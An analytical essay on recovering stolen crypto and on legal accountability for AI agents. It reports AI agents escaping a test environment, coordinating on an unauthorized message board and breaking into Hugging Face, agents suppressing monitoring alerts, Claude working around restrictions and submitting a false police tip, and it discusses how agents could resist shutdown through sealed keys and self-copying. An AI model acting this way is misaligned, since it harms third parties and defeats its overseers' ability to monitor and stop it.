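In February 2022 hackers stole 120,000 tokens, worth more than $320 million, from Wormhole, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Tai Mo Shan, an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto, replaced the missing money within a day and took over the legal rights to the stolen assets.

The hackers did little for almost a year, then in January 2023 used an application called Oasis to put most of the money into vaults as collateral for a loan. Tai Mo Shan then learned that Oazo Apps, the British company behind Oasis, was technically able to take assets out of those vaults, and asked the High Court in London for help.

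On February 21, 2023, the court told Oazo to "take all necessary steps as soon as reasonably practicable" to seize the assets and transfer them to a wallet controlled by Tai Mo Shan's lawyers. Oazo did so the same day, according to *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024), an article by English lawyers who believed the order was the first of its kind. The court's reasons are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the judge weighed the risks of making a company use a weakness in its own software.

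According to OODA Loop, Oasis said that outside security researchers had recently told it about a "previously unknown vulnerability" in the way its administrator keys worked. It added that the keys existed "with the sole intention to protect user assets". These statements are compatible if Oasis had kept the keys to make repairs and hadn't realized how much else they could do. That would not be very reassuring for customers, who had no way to know about a power that the company itself had overlooked.

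The legal process took another 17 months, though the hackers never responded. In May 2024 Judge Pelling let Tai Mo Shan serve the hackers by sending their wallets tokens that linked to the court papers (Pelling, 2024, *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Persons Unknown*). He gave them 31 days to reply, which is longer than the usual period for a defendant in North Korea. He thought there was limited evidence connecting them to that country.

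By July Tai Mo Shan had a New York judgment that the assets belonged to it, and Oazo agreed to hand them over. In *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited* (Pelling, 2024), the judge still delayed the transfer by three days in case the hackers wanted to object. He did so "with some hesitation", remarking that "there has to be an end to this process". Tai Mo Shan's law firm, Kobre & Kim (2024), says its client received tokens worth more than $400 million, which exceeded the value of what the hackers had stolen because prices had risen.

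The wait was expensive for Tai Mo Shan, which had to pay its lawyers while the value of the assets ranged from roughly $150 million to $500 million. But it gave absent defendants several chances to say that the court had identified the wrong people or the wrong wallet. The Sui validators and Arbitrum's council gave no comparable chance before they acted.

The recovery also worried DeFi users who had done nothing wrong. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* describes a debate about whether a service can call itself decentralized if a few key-holders can replace its code. Oasis ran on top of the lending system MakerDAO, and the court could get the money through a company in its jurisdiction that had the right keys, without changing MakerDAO or Ethereum.

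### Freezing a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer usually has an administrator key that can put an address on a blacklist. The contract then rejects any transfer from that address, so the owner still has the tokens but can't spend them. Other users notice nothing, because neither the blockchain nor the rest of the token has changed.

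The amounts that issuers have frozen vary widely. Elem and Talmon mention that Circle froze $75,000 in USDC in connection with the Tornado Cash sanctions, and that Tether froze $182 million in USDT in January 2026 in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. The January freeze was Tether's largest up to then.

Ten months later, the issuers froze far more after hackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. The hackers took most of it in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that two analytics firms blamed a North Korean group. Tether froze 971 million USDT within 37 minutes of the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether's total soon passed 1.5 billion. The two companies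 froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026).

Arbitrum's council also intervened, helping to raise the frozen share of the stolen funds to about 44 percent, according to an estimate from the analytics firm Elliptic in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). But Ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them, and two days after the theft the hackers still had more than 420,000 Ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion.

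By mid-November, Binance had obtained a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi (DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*). According to Colliander's *Domstol fryser miljarder efter historiens största kryptokupp* (2026), the order also affected 18 crypto companies that nobody had accused of wrongdoing. On December 1, a judge there approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen assets to hand them over. The recovered money is to be kept separate until the court decides who owns it (Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026)).

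Around the same time, Arbitrum's token holders were voting on whether to release the 8,426 Ether and 74.6 million ARB, the network's token, that their council had frozen. The vote had reached the minimum turnout, with 160.6 million ARB in favor, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). If the token holders refused to release money that a judge wanted returned, the judge would have to find someone to give orders to, much as Judge William Orrick had to in the Ooki case before he settled for removing the website.

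In the United States, the ability to freeze tokens is becoming a legal requirement for stablecoin issuers. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires issuers to have the technical ability to seize, freeze, destroy or block the transfer of their tokens, and to do so when lawfully ordered. An order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers whose tokens trade on American platforms must have the same ability. The law takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

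The Act therefore rules out a regulated American stablecoin that, like Tornado Cash's pools, nobody controls. But an order that meets the Act's conditions would rarely arrive within 37 minutes. Tether and Circle froze more than a third of the money stolen from Binance before any court acted, so fast rescues will still depend largely on the issuers' own judgment.

### How much is speed worth?

Elem and Talmon examined 52 emergency interventions in detail. A small group of key-holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes and a council or committee in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks. They suggest that designers choose between these arrangements by estimating

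Expected cost = *C* + Σ *p* × (*T* × *D* + *B*)

*C* is the cost of the distrust that an emergency power causes even if nobody ever uses it. The sum covers each type of attack, where *p* is its probability, *T* the time needed to stop it, *D* the loss per minute and *B* the disruption to everyone else.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an attack that drains $1 million a minute. The expected loss is $3 million if key-holders take 30 minutes to stop it, and $9 million if a committee takes 90 minutes. If both would disrupt other users equally, the key-holders are the better choice as long as the extra distrust they cause costs less than $6 million.

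The formula shows what the choice depends on, but it assumes a steady rate of theft, which real thefts don't follow. In April 2026 attackers took $285 million from the trading service Drift in 12 minutes, so key-holders who needed 30 minutes to respond would have been too late to prevent any of it. In the Binance theft, Tether and Circle froze money after it had left the exchange, which they could do because they controlled the token wherever it went. For the largest thefts, how far a power reaches may therefore matter more than whether it is used an hour sooner.

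Votes had the highest success rate in the study, at 88 percent, compared with 54 percent for committees and 38 percent for key-holders. These rates are hard to compare, because there were only five votes and most concerned recovering money that someone had already frozen, as on Sui. The study also found that narrow interventions, such as freezing one account, contained attacks at least as well as broad ones. If that holds up, there is seldom a good reason to halt a whole network.

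### The power to censor

A blacklist works the same way whether the person on it is a thief or a political opponent. Tether's freeze of the Venezuelan oil money was not a response to a hack. Elem and Talmon also list a case in which World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to the Trump family, blacklisted a wallet with about $107 million of its tokens. The wallet belonged to Justin Sun, one of the company's largest investors, who said the freeze was unjustified.

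Defenders of emergency powers usually answer that rules can limit those powers. Sui's upgrade, for example, covered only two transactions, and Arbitrum's council had to leave the final decision to a vote. These limits are valuable, but the people who hold the powers can often change the limits, and a government can pressure those people, so protection against censorship is complete only if nobody has such powers.

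That protection from developers can also leave users more exposed to attackers, as an attack on the trading service Balancer showed in November 2025. Balancer's developers had given themselves a limited period in which they could pause each pool of money. The attack succeeded in the pools where that period had run out. In newer pools where it hadn't, the developers paused trading and contained the loss.

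I think most people would choose the newer pools for their savings if they knew who could pause the pools and for how long. Someone who expects their own government to freeze their money might reasonably choose differently. Oasis users, and to some extent Arbitrum users, couldn't make this choice properly because they didn't know what power others had.

### Liability for those who can intervene

People who can stop a theft may also be held liable for what they do. Travers Smith warns that if Arbitrum's council traced stolen money to the wrong account and emptied it, the owner might sue whoever received the money, and perhaps the council too. The risk grows with the number of accounts. Binance says it has followed the stolen funds to about 26,000 addresses, some of which could easily belong to people who received the money innocently.

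Victims might also sue someone who could have helped but didn't. In *Tulip Trading*, a company that said it had lost access to its bitcoin argued that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help it get the coins back. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal held that the argument was serious enough for a trial and that the outcome would depend largely on how much control the developers really had. The case ended the next year without a trial, so it is still unsettled whether developers owe such a duty.

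Developers can reduce both risks by giving up their keys, but then they can't rescue anybody. Legislators who want developers to keep their keys could protect anyone who freezes funds in good faith for a short time, provided that the key-holder notifies the owner and goes to court promptly. The GENIUS Act's requirements for a lawful order would be a reasonable model for the court stage. Without some protection for the initial freeze, a cautious key-holder may wait for a judge, and by then the money will often be gone.

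## Legal action after software agents broke rules on their own

The High Court in London could recover the Wormhole money because a British company held the right keys. Courts can deal even more easily with a company that runs AI agents on its own computers, because they can find the company and it can switch the agents off. But an agent may do something illegal that nobody at the company asked for or knew about, which makes it harder to say what the company did wrong.

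### A shopping bot in St. Gallen

In 2014 the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper. Every week it spent up to $100 in bitcoin on a random item from an online black market. The seller mailed the item to a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland, which put it on display. The purchases included fake designer jeans, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

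Prosecutors seized the exhibits and the bot in January 2015, the morning after the exhibition closed. Only people could have faced punishment, although some headlines said the police had arrested a robot. One of the artists, Domagoj Smoljo, had already told The Guardian that they were responsible for whatever the bot did because they had run the code. Three months later, prosecutors dropped the case and returned everything except the ecstasy, which they destroyed. According to the artists, the prosecutors decided that public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the drugs.

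The prosecutors excused the artists because of the work's public value, so the case doesn't show whether the artists could have blamed the bot's random choices. Randomness would have been a poor excuse. If one in five of the items the bot could afford was illegal to own, the chance of buying at least one in twelve weekly purchases was 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 percent, so the artists could be almost certain of receiving something illegal even though they didn't know what would arrive.

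An AI company usually has a better excuse, since it gives its agents a lawful task and may not expect them to break the law while doing it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. It meant to keep the agents in a closed environment without internet access, but hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test or attack another company.

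METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the test, but METR thought most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

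The known damage was limited. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said they had affected no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and ended it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI didn't realize its own agents were responsible until days later, after someone had alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

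Officials knew whom to ask for an explanation because the agents had an owner. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes an August letter in which a group of state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records and complained that the company had never confirmed that the test environment was sealed. Alabama then opened its own investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. California sent one on September 30.

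OpenAI's records are also better than those most investigators get, and human intruders seldom leave anything comparable. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR could read what the agents had written. Some agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). However, a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts.

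However, OpenAI decides who sees most of these records. California says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Investigators may need a court order to see a company's logs, which they would not need to read a public blockchain.

### California's claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. Two groups of nonprofits had already gone to court that autumn.

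| Plaintiff | Date filed | Defendants | Legal basis | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | September 29 | OpenAI | California's computer crime law, through its Unfair Competition Law | A ban on unauthorized access, lawyers' fees |
| Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen | November 12 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair Competition Law | Court orders |
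| State of California | November 16 | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Court orders, penalties, restitution, profits |

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A public nuisance interferes with rights a whole community shares, as when a factory pollutes a river. A court can order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance, which lawyers call abatement.

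In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be hazardous in an environment they could escape from, without watching them properly. He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight while it was breaking its own internal policies.

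The deception claim may be easier to prove. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the company didn't intend to. A judge could therefore find OpenAI liable for its promises without deciding what its staff knew about the agents. A large AI company also publishes a great deal about its safety practices, unlike Avraham Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who dealt almost entirely with software, so a plaintiff has many statements to compare with the facts.

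Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices, end the nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He also wants each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm, to pay a $2,500 penalty for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI.

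A court could instead count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted violations this way. If a court treated OpenAI's promises similarly, the penalty could be much larger.

The court orders would probably matter more for public safety than the money. A judge here, unlike the judge in the Ooki case, can give orders to a company that is able to carry them out, and can punish it for contempt if it disobeys. The orders would be hard to word, because an order never to lose control of an agent would be too vague to enforce, and a detailed list of precautions could be out of date within months.

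### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He added that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals.

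OpenAI wasn't alone. The nonprofits' lawsuit against five companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), refers to reports that several of the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which their models had acted without human intervention. But a company can't usually excuse a dangerous practice by showing that its competitors do the same. The reports could help OpenAI if they show that the whole industry honestly misjudged how well it could contain its models. They could also hurt OpenAI, because a careful company should expect a problem that is common across its industry.

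Pusateri's claim of transparency is harder to accept in full. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but Bonta says he can't judge because the company refused to give him the details.

### What was foreseeable?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue machines as "science fiction fantasies". His complaint makes roughly these points:

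- OpenAI had been warning about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could be destructive or deceptive in pursuit of a task.
- It deliberately tested them without the safeguards it puts on its public products.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

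The third point is weaker than it sounds. To find out how dangerous a model could be in a criminal's hands, a company has to test it without the safeguards that would make it refuse. If OpenAI had left the safeguards on, it would have learned less about the risk. A fairer criticism is that when a company removes one protection, it should strengthen the others, especially the barrier between the test and the internet.

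The fourth point is the most damaging if true. LASST alleges in its complaint, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, that agents had reached the internet by May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in. It also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11.

OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That could be consistent with the July 5 shutdown if the employees who took the system offline saw that something was wrong but didn't realize that their own agents had caused it. Their messages from that week could show what they thought they were fixing.

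The court will also have to decide how specific a prediction the law requires. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that the agents would target Hugging Face, but American courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. By that standard, California has a strong case if OpenAI knew about the earlier escapes, because it should then have expected the agents to harm somebody. If OpenAI didn't know, the case is only moderate.

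### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law doesn't make developers liable for everything their AI does. A defendant may still use other defenses and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault. OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agents chose on their own to attack Hugging Face, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to, using many of the same facts.

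LASST invokes AB 316. Its suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which punishes anyone who "knowingly" and without permission enters someone else's computer system or causes another person to do so. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group says OpenAI can't pass that responsibility on to the agents, because it developed and deployed them.

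Even if that is right, LASST still has to prove knowledge, and AB 316 doesn't help with that. LASST could try to prove it in two ways.

One approach is to show that OpenAI's staff knew the agents were out of control and carried on, which LASST alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But staff could have known that the agents had escaped without knowing that they would break into another company.

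The other is to treat what the agents knew as what OpenAI knew. Courts often do this with employees. If a salesman knowingly lies to a customer, his employer usually can't avoid liability by saying its directors didn't know. But an AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, and there is no settled rule for attributing its "knowledge" to anyone. The comparison might not favor LASST either, because an employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who acted outside his job, and some of the agents had described their own conduct as out of scope.

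LASST also has to show that it was harmed, since it doesn't own Hugging Face or any of the stolen data. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy, so the claim has some chance of succeeding. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but that there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. He may have been thinking of its new owner, Nvidia, which sells OpenAI many of its chips. Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for about $13 billion, according to CNBC's report in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

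OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit".

California's suit needs AB 316 less, and the opening pages of its complaint don't mention it. Bonta accuses OpenAI of bad decisions and misleading statements by its own people, so blaming the agents wouldn't answer the charge. He made the same point at a press conference, rejecting the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No ruling in any of the three cases was public by early December 2026.

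### How developers stopped their own agents

OpenAI stopped some of its work without a court order. In August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This happened about a month after the company announced the overhaul, so its first round of changes evidently hadn't solved the problem.

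OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company changed afterwards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. It has also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's halt system works because the agents depend on models running on computers the company controls. Nobody could have stopped Tornado Cash in a similar way, and the system wouldn't work on an agent that runs on someone else's computers and pays its own bills. It also can't reverse what an agent has already done, such as copying a dataset.

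The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI didn't know about it until later. A halt system like this would have helped only if someone had noticed the agents sooner, so better monitoring was at least as important.

Monitoring may also get harder. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

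OpenAI may argue that these voluntary measures have already fixed the problem and that a court order is unnecessary. Bonta can answer, much as the Tornado Cash users answered the Treasury, that a company that changed its practices voluntarily can change them back. OpenAI's new rules could also help him draft an order, because a judge who doesn't know how to define safe testing could require the company to keep doing what it says it does now, including the 35-second limit.

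### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had come up against a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

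In July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A person who deliberately gave the police a false tip could be prosecuted in Pennsylvania, where it is a crime to knowingly give them certain kinds of false information. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, so it is hard to see whom a prosecutor could charge. A civil suit is more promising because the plaintiff can focus on how the company ran its tests. The nonprofits' complaint cites the false tip alongside more serious incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

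The tip also shows that an incident's severity is a poor predictor of whether anyone will notice it. Hugging Face had its own security staff and a strong reason to look for intruders. The police site received the tip among other useless messages, and because of its spam filter, nobody had a reason to ask where it came from. Only Anthropic had the records that connected the tip to Claude, and they were of no use until someone there looked at them.

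Companies may not look hard enough for incidents if finding them leads to lawsuits. According to KQED, California's law on advanced AI didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Much of what plaintiffs know about these incidents comes from reports the companies published, and the 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint came from OpenAI's answers to his office. A company that searches its logs and publishes the results can therefore expect plaintiffs to use them in court, and it may have nothing to disclose if it never searches. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep logs and report serious incidents within a fixed time, and by penalizing a failure to report more heavily than the incident itself.

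## AI agents that hold their own keys and money

OpenAI could pause its agents because they ran on its own computers. A self-custodial agent, which holds the only usable keys to its own funds or accounts, might keep running after its developer loses control of it or loses interest. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain other computing power, and calls them rogue but "not truly sovereign". The post predicts that truly sovereign agents will exist sooner or later. So far there have been only small experiments, in which people kept more control than the publicity suggested.

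### How a program can keep a key secret

Normally, whoever runs a computer can read everything in its memory, including any private key. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that prevents this. An agent can create its key there, where neither its developer nor the machine's owner can read it. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program it is running.

The seal protects the key, but the machine's owner can still switch the machine off. To keep running after that, an agent would need a copy of itself elsewhere, for instance on a network whose members rent out their computers for cryptocurrency.

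A developer can also give up control for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) mentions an agent called tee_hee_he, which had its own X account and Ethereum wallet. No developer could act as the agent while the experiment ran, but the design included a timed release so the credentials could be recovered.

Most AI agents are much less independent. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) explain in *Trustless Autonomy* that an ordinary agent's owner pays for its language model and can stop at any moment, and that the company providing the model can ban the account. They put the market value of all decentralized agents at $10 billion in December 2024. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, cite $8.6 billion for the same month. Such valuations depend heavily on the prices of traded tokens, so they are a poor measure of how much money the agents control. Allen, Anchuri and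 colleagues (2026) concluded in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that crypto and AI were "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration".

### What happened at Spore.fun

The best-documented experiment is Spore.fun, launched in December 2024 by a team from Phala Network, which runs a network of sealed processors. Each Spore.fun agent launched its own cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

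For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the blockchain and interviewed two of the main developers. The second generation had two agents, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By May 18 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

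Spore.fun therefore showed that an agent can raise money, pay for its own computing and start new agents without a person approving each step, but not that it can support itself for long. The money came from speculators during a boom, and all 13 descendants were gone within five months of the launch.

People also intervened repeatedly. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice because automated traders known as snipers ruined launches by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared. The agents depended on X to attract buyers, and X limits how much an account can post, requires a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. The developers could also end any agent at will with a "kill switch".

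Phala nevertheless advertises agents that "evolve without human intervention". Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the original developers can't terminate Spore.fun's agents, which contradicts their field study. The developers may have removed the kill switch since then, but the later paper doesn't mention this. The field study is better evidence because it draws on interviews with the developers and records the changes they made. A developer who can't read an agent's sealed key may also still be able to stop the program.

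The agents did become hard to predict. Two of them, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. After about two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his offspring, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' stored memories and some randomness in the model, and see no sign of conscious intent. In another case, strangers repeated an insult so often that an agent began to use it. An agent's later behavior may therefore depend partly on people its developer has never met.

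### From experiments to forecasts

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

1. A sponsor pays for the agent and can shut it down.
2. The agent earns at least what it costs to run, but a single host can still shut it down.
3. The agent starts copies of itself faster than others remove them.
4. The agent also rewrites its own tools and strategy as conditions change.

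They accept that nobody has built a level 4 agent but think one could be built soon. Spore.fun's original agent arguably reached level 2 for a while. Its offspring looked like level 3, but developers repaired the system when it failed.

Level 2 may not require much money. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, $200 would cover the $168 needed to run the model nonstop for a week. But these figures come from different systems, and one week of earnings doesn't show that an agent can sustain that income. The paper also cites a test in which agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

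### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates three new kinds of harm. In their hypothetical example, a person tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

- **Autonomy.** Nobody may be able to remove the contract or reverse the payments, so it could keep attracting victims after the agent itself has stopped.
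- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to the agent, or even tell that an agent was responsible.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract can guarantee payment, so the agent could hire suppliers and accomplices who would otherwise have no reason to trust it.

The real incidents they describe are milder. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone $450,000 worth of a token instead of the intended $100 worth. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in Ether. Both agents lost funds they already held, so neither case resembles the pyramid scheme. A third case comes closer. An agent that researchers at Alibaba were developing started mining cryptocurrency without being told to, but the researchers were there to notice it.

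Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents can operate on a larger scale than people, make unusual mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. The reply is fairly convincing for autonomy, because a scheme could begin without anyone deciding to commit a crime. It is weaker for automaticity, since human criminals can use the same contracts.

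Anonymity may help an agent more than it helps a person. Investigators often identify criminals when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that spends its income only on computing power might never need to make that exchange.

### Would the threat of liability deter anyone?

Qu and colleagues dispute the claim that legal liability will discourage developers from releasing such agents, because the claim assumes there will be an owner whom a court can find. An agent may keep running after the person who launched it has lost control of it or lost interest. People who act out of curiosity, ideology or malice may not care about the legal risk, especially if launching an agent is cheap.

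Deployers who want to make money from their agents should be easier to deter than those who don't. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share their income with their developers, either through a common wallet or by paying a kind of tax. Each payment leaves a public record that may lead to the developer, and a common wallet lets the developer cut off the agent's money by withdrawing it. The hardest person to deter is someone who releases an agent as an experiment and expects nothing in return.

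Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, distinguish an "accountability gap", where nobody can find a responsible person, from an "incapacitation gap", where the responsible person can't change the system. They argue that either gap defeats regulation that works by giving people rules. Their example of incapacitation is Tornado Cash, which kept running after a Dutch court sent Alexey Pertsev to prison. But Tornado Cash lost most of its users within weeks of the American sanctions, even though its pools hadn't changed. A government can therefore reduce a program's effects without being able to stop it. Cutting off customers might have less effect on an agent that trades with its own money, so cutting off its suppliers would matter more.

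### The things an agent still has to buy

An agent needs several things that other people provide, and each of them is a possible point of control.

| What the agent needs | Who could refuse | What limits the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies, owners of rented machines | Some hosts can't see what a sealed program is doing |
| A language model | The company that runs the model | Anyone with enough hardware can run a model released for download |
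| Money it can spend | Exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Ether and bitcoin have no issuer |
| Customers or an audience | X, web hosts, trading sites | Less strict sites may accept it |

These controls have gaps. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points out that companies already sell access to downloadable models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist.

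They are probably right, but making such agents rare would still be a considerable achievement. A government could require companies that sell model access without accounts to identify their customers. Some agents would move to sellers in other countries, but those sellers might charge more or offer worse models, which would make it harder for the agents to cover their costs.

Constant expenses also make an agent more vulnerable than an immutable contract. Tornado Cash's pools can stay on Ethereum indefinitely without earning anything, because users pay the network's fees, but an agent stops running if it can't pay for computing. However, Hu and Fangting (2026) note in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that such an agent can only go bankrupt, and that anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money.

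Partial refusals can work against an agent that copies itself. Suppose each copy starts a new one every 10 days on average, and hosts find and remove each copy after an average of 8 days. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and 100 copies shrink to about 11 after ten generations. If hosts take 12 days, each copy leaves 1.2 successors and the 100 grow to about 620. Modestly faster removal could therefore decide whether the agent survives. By contrast, a partial boycott by validators made little difference to Tornado Cash. The calculation assumes that copies don't learn to avoid stricter hosts, but a level 4 agent might.

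In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong are more pessimistic, because each supplier can say that somebody else is responsible for what the agent does. They write, for example, that validators who refuse particular transactions break the network's rules and face penalties, but most large builders on Ethereum left out Tornado Cash transactions for a time and the network didn't penalize them. Suppliers may have no duty to intervene now, but legislators could give them one.

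### An agent causes a loss after its deployer has vanished

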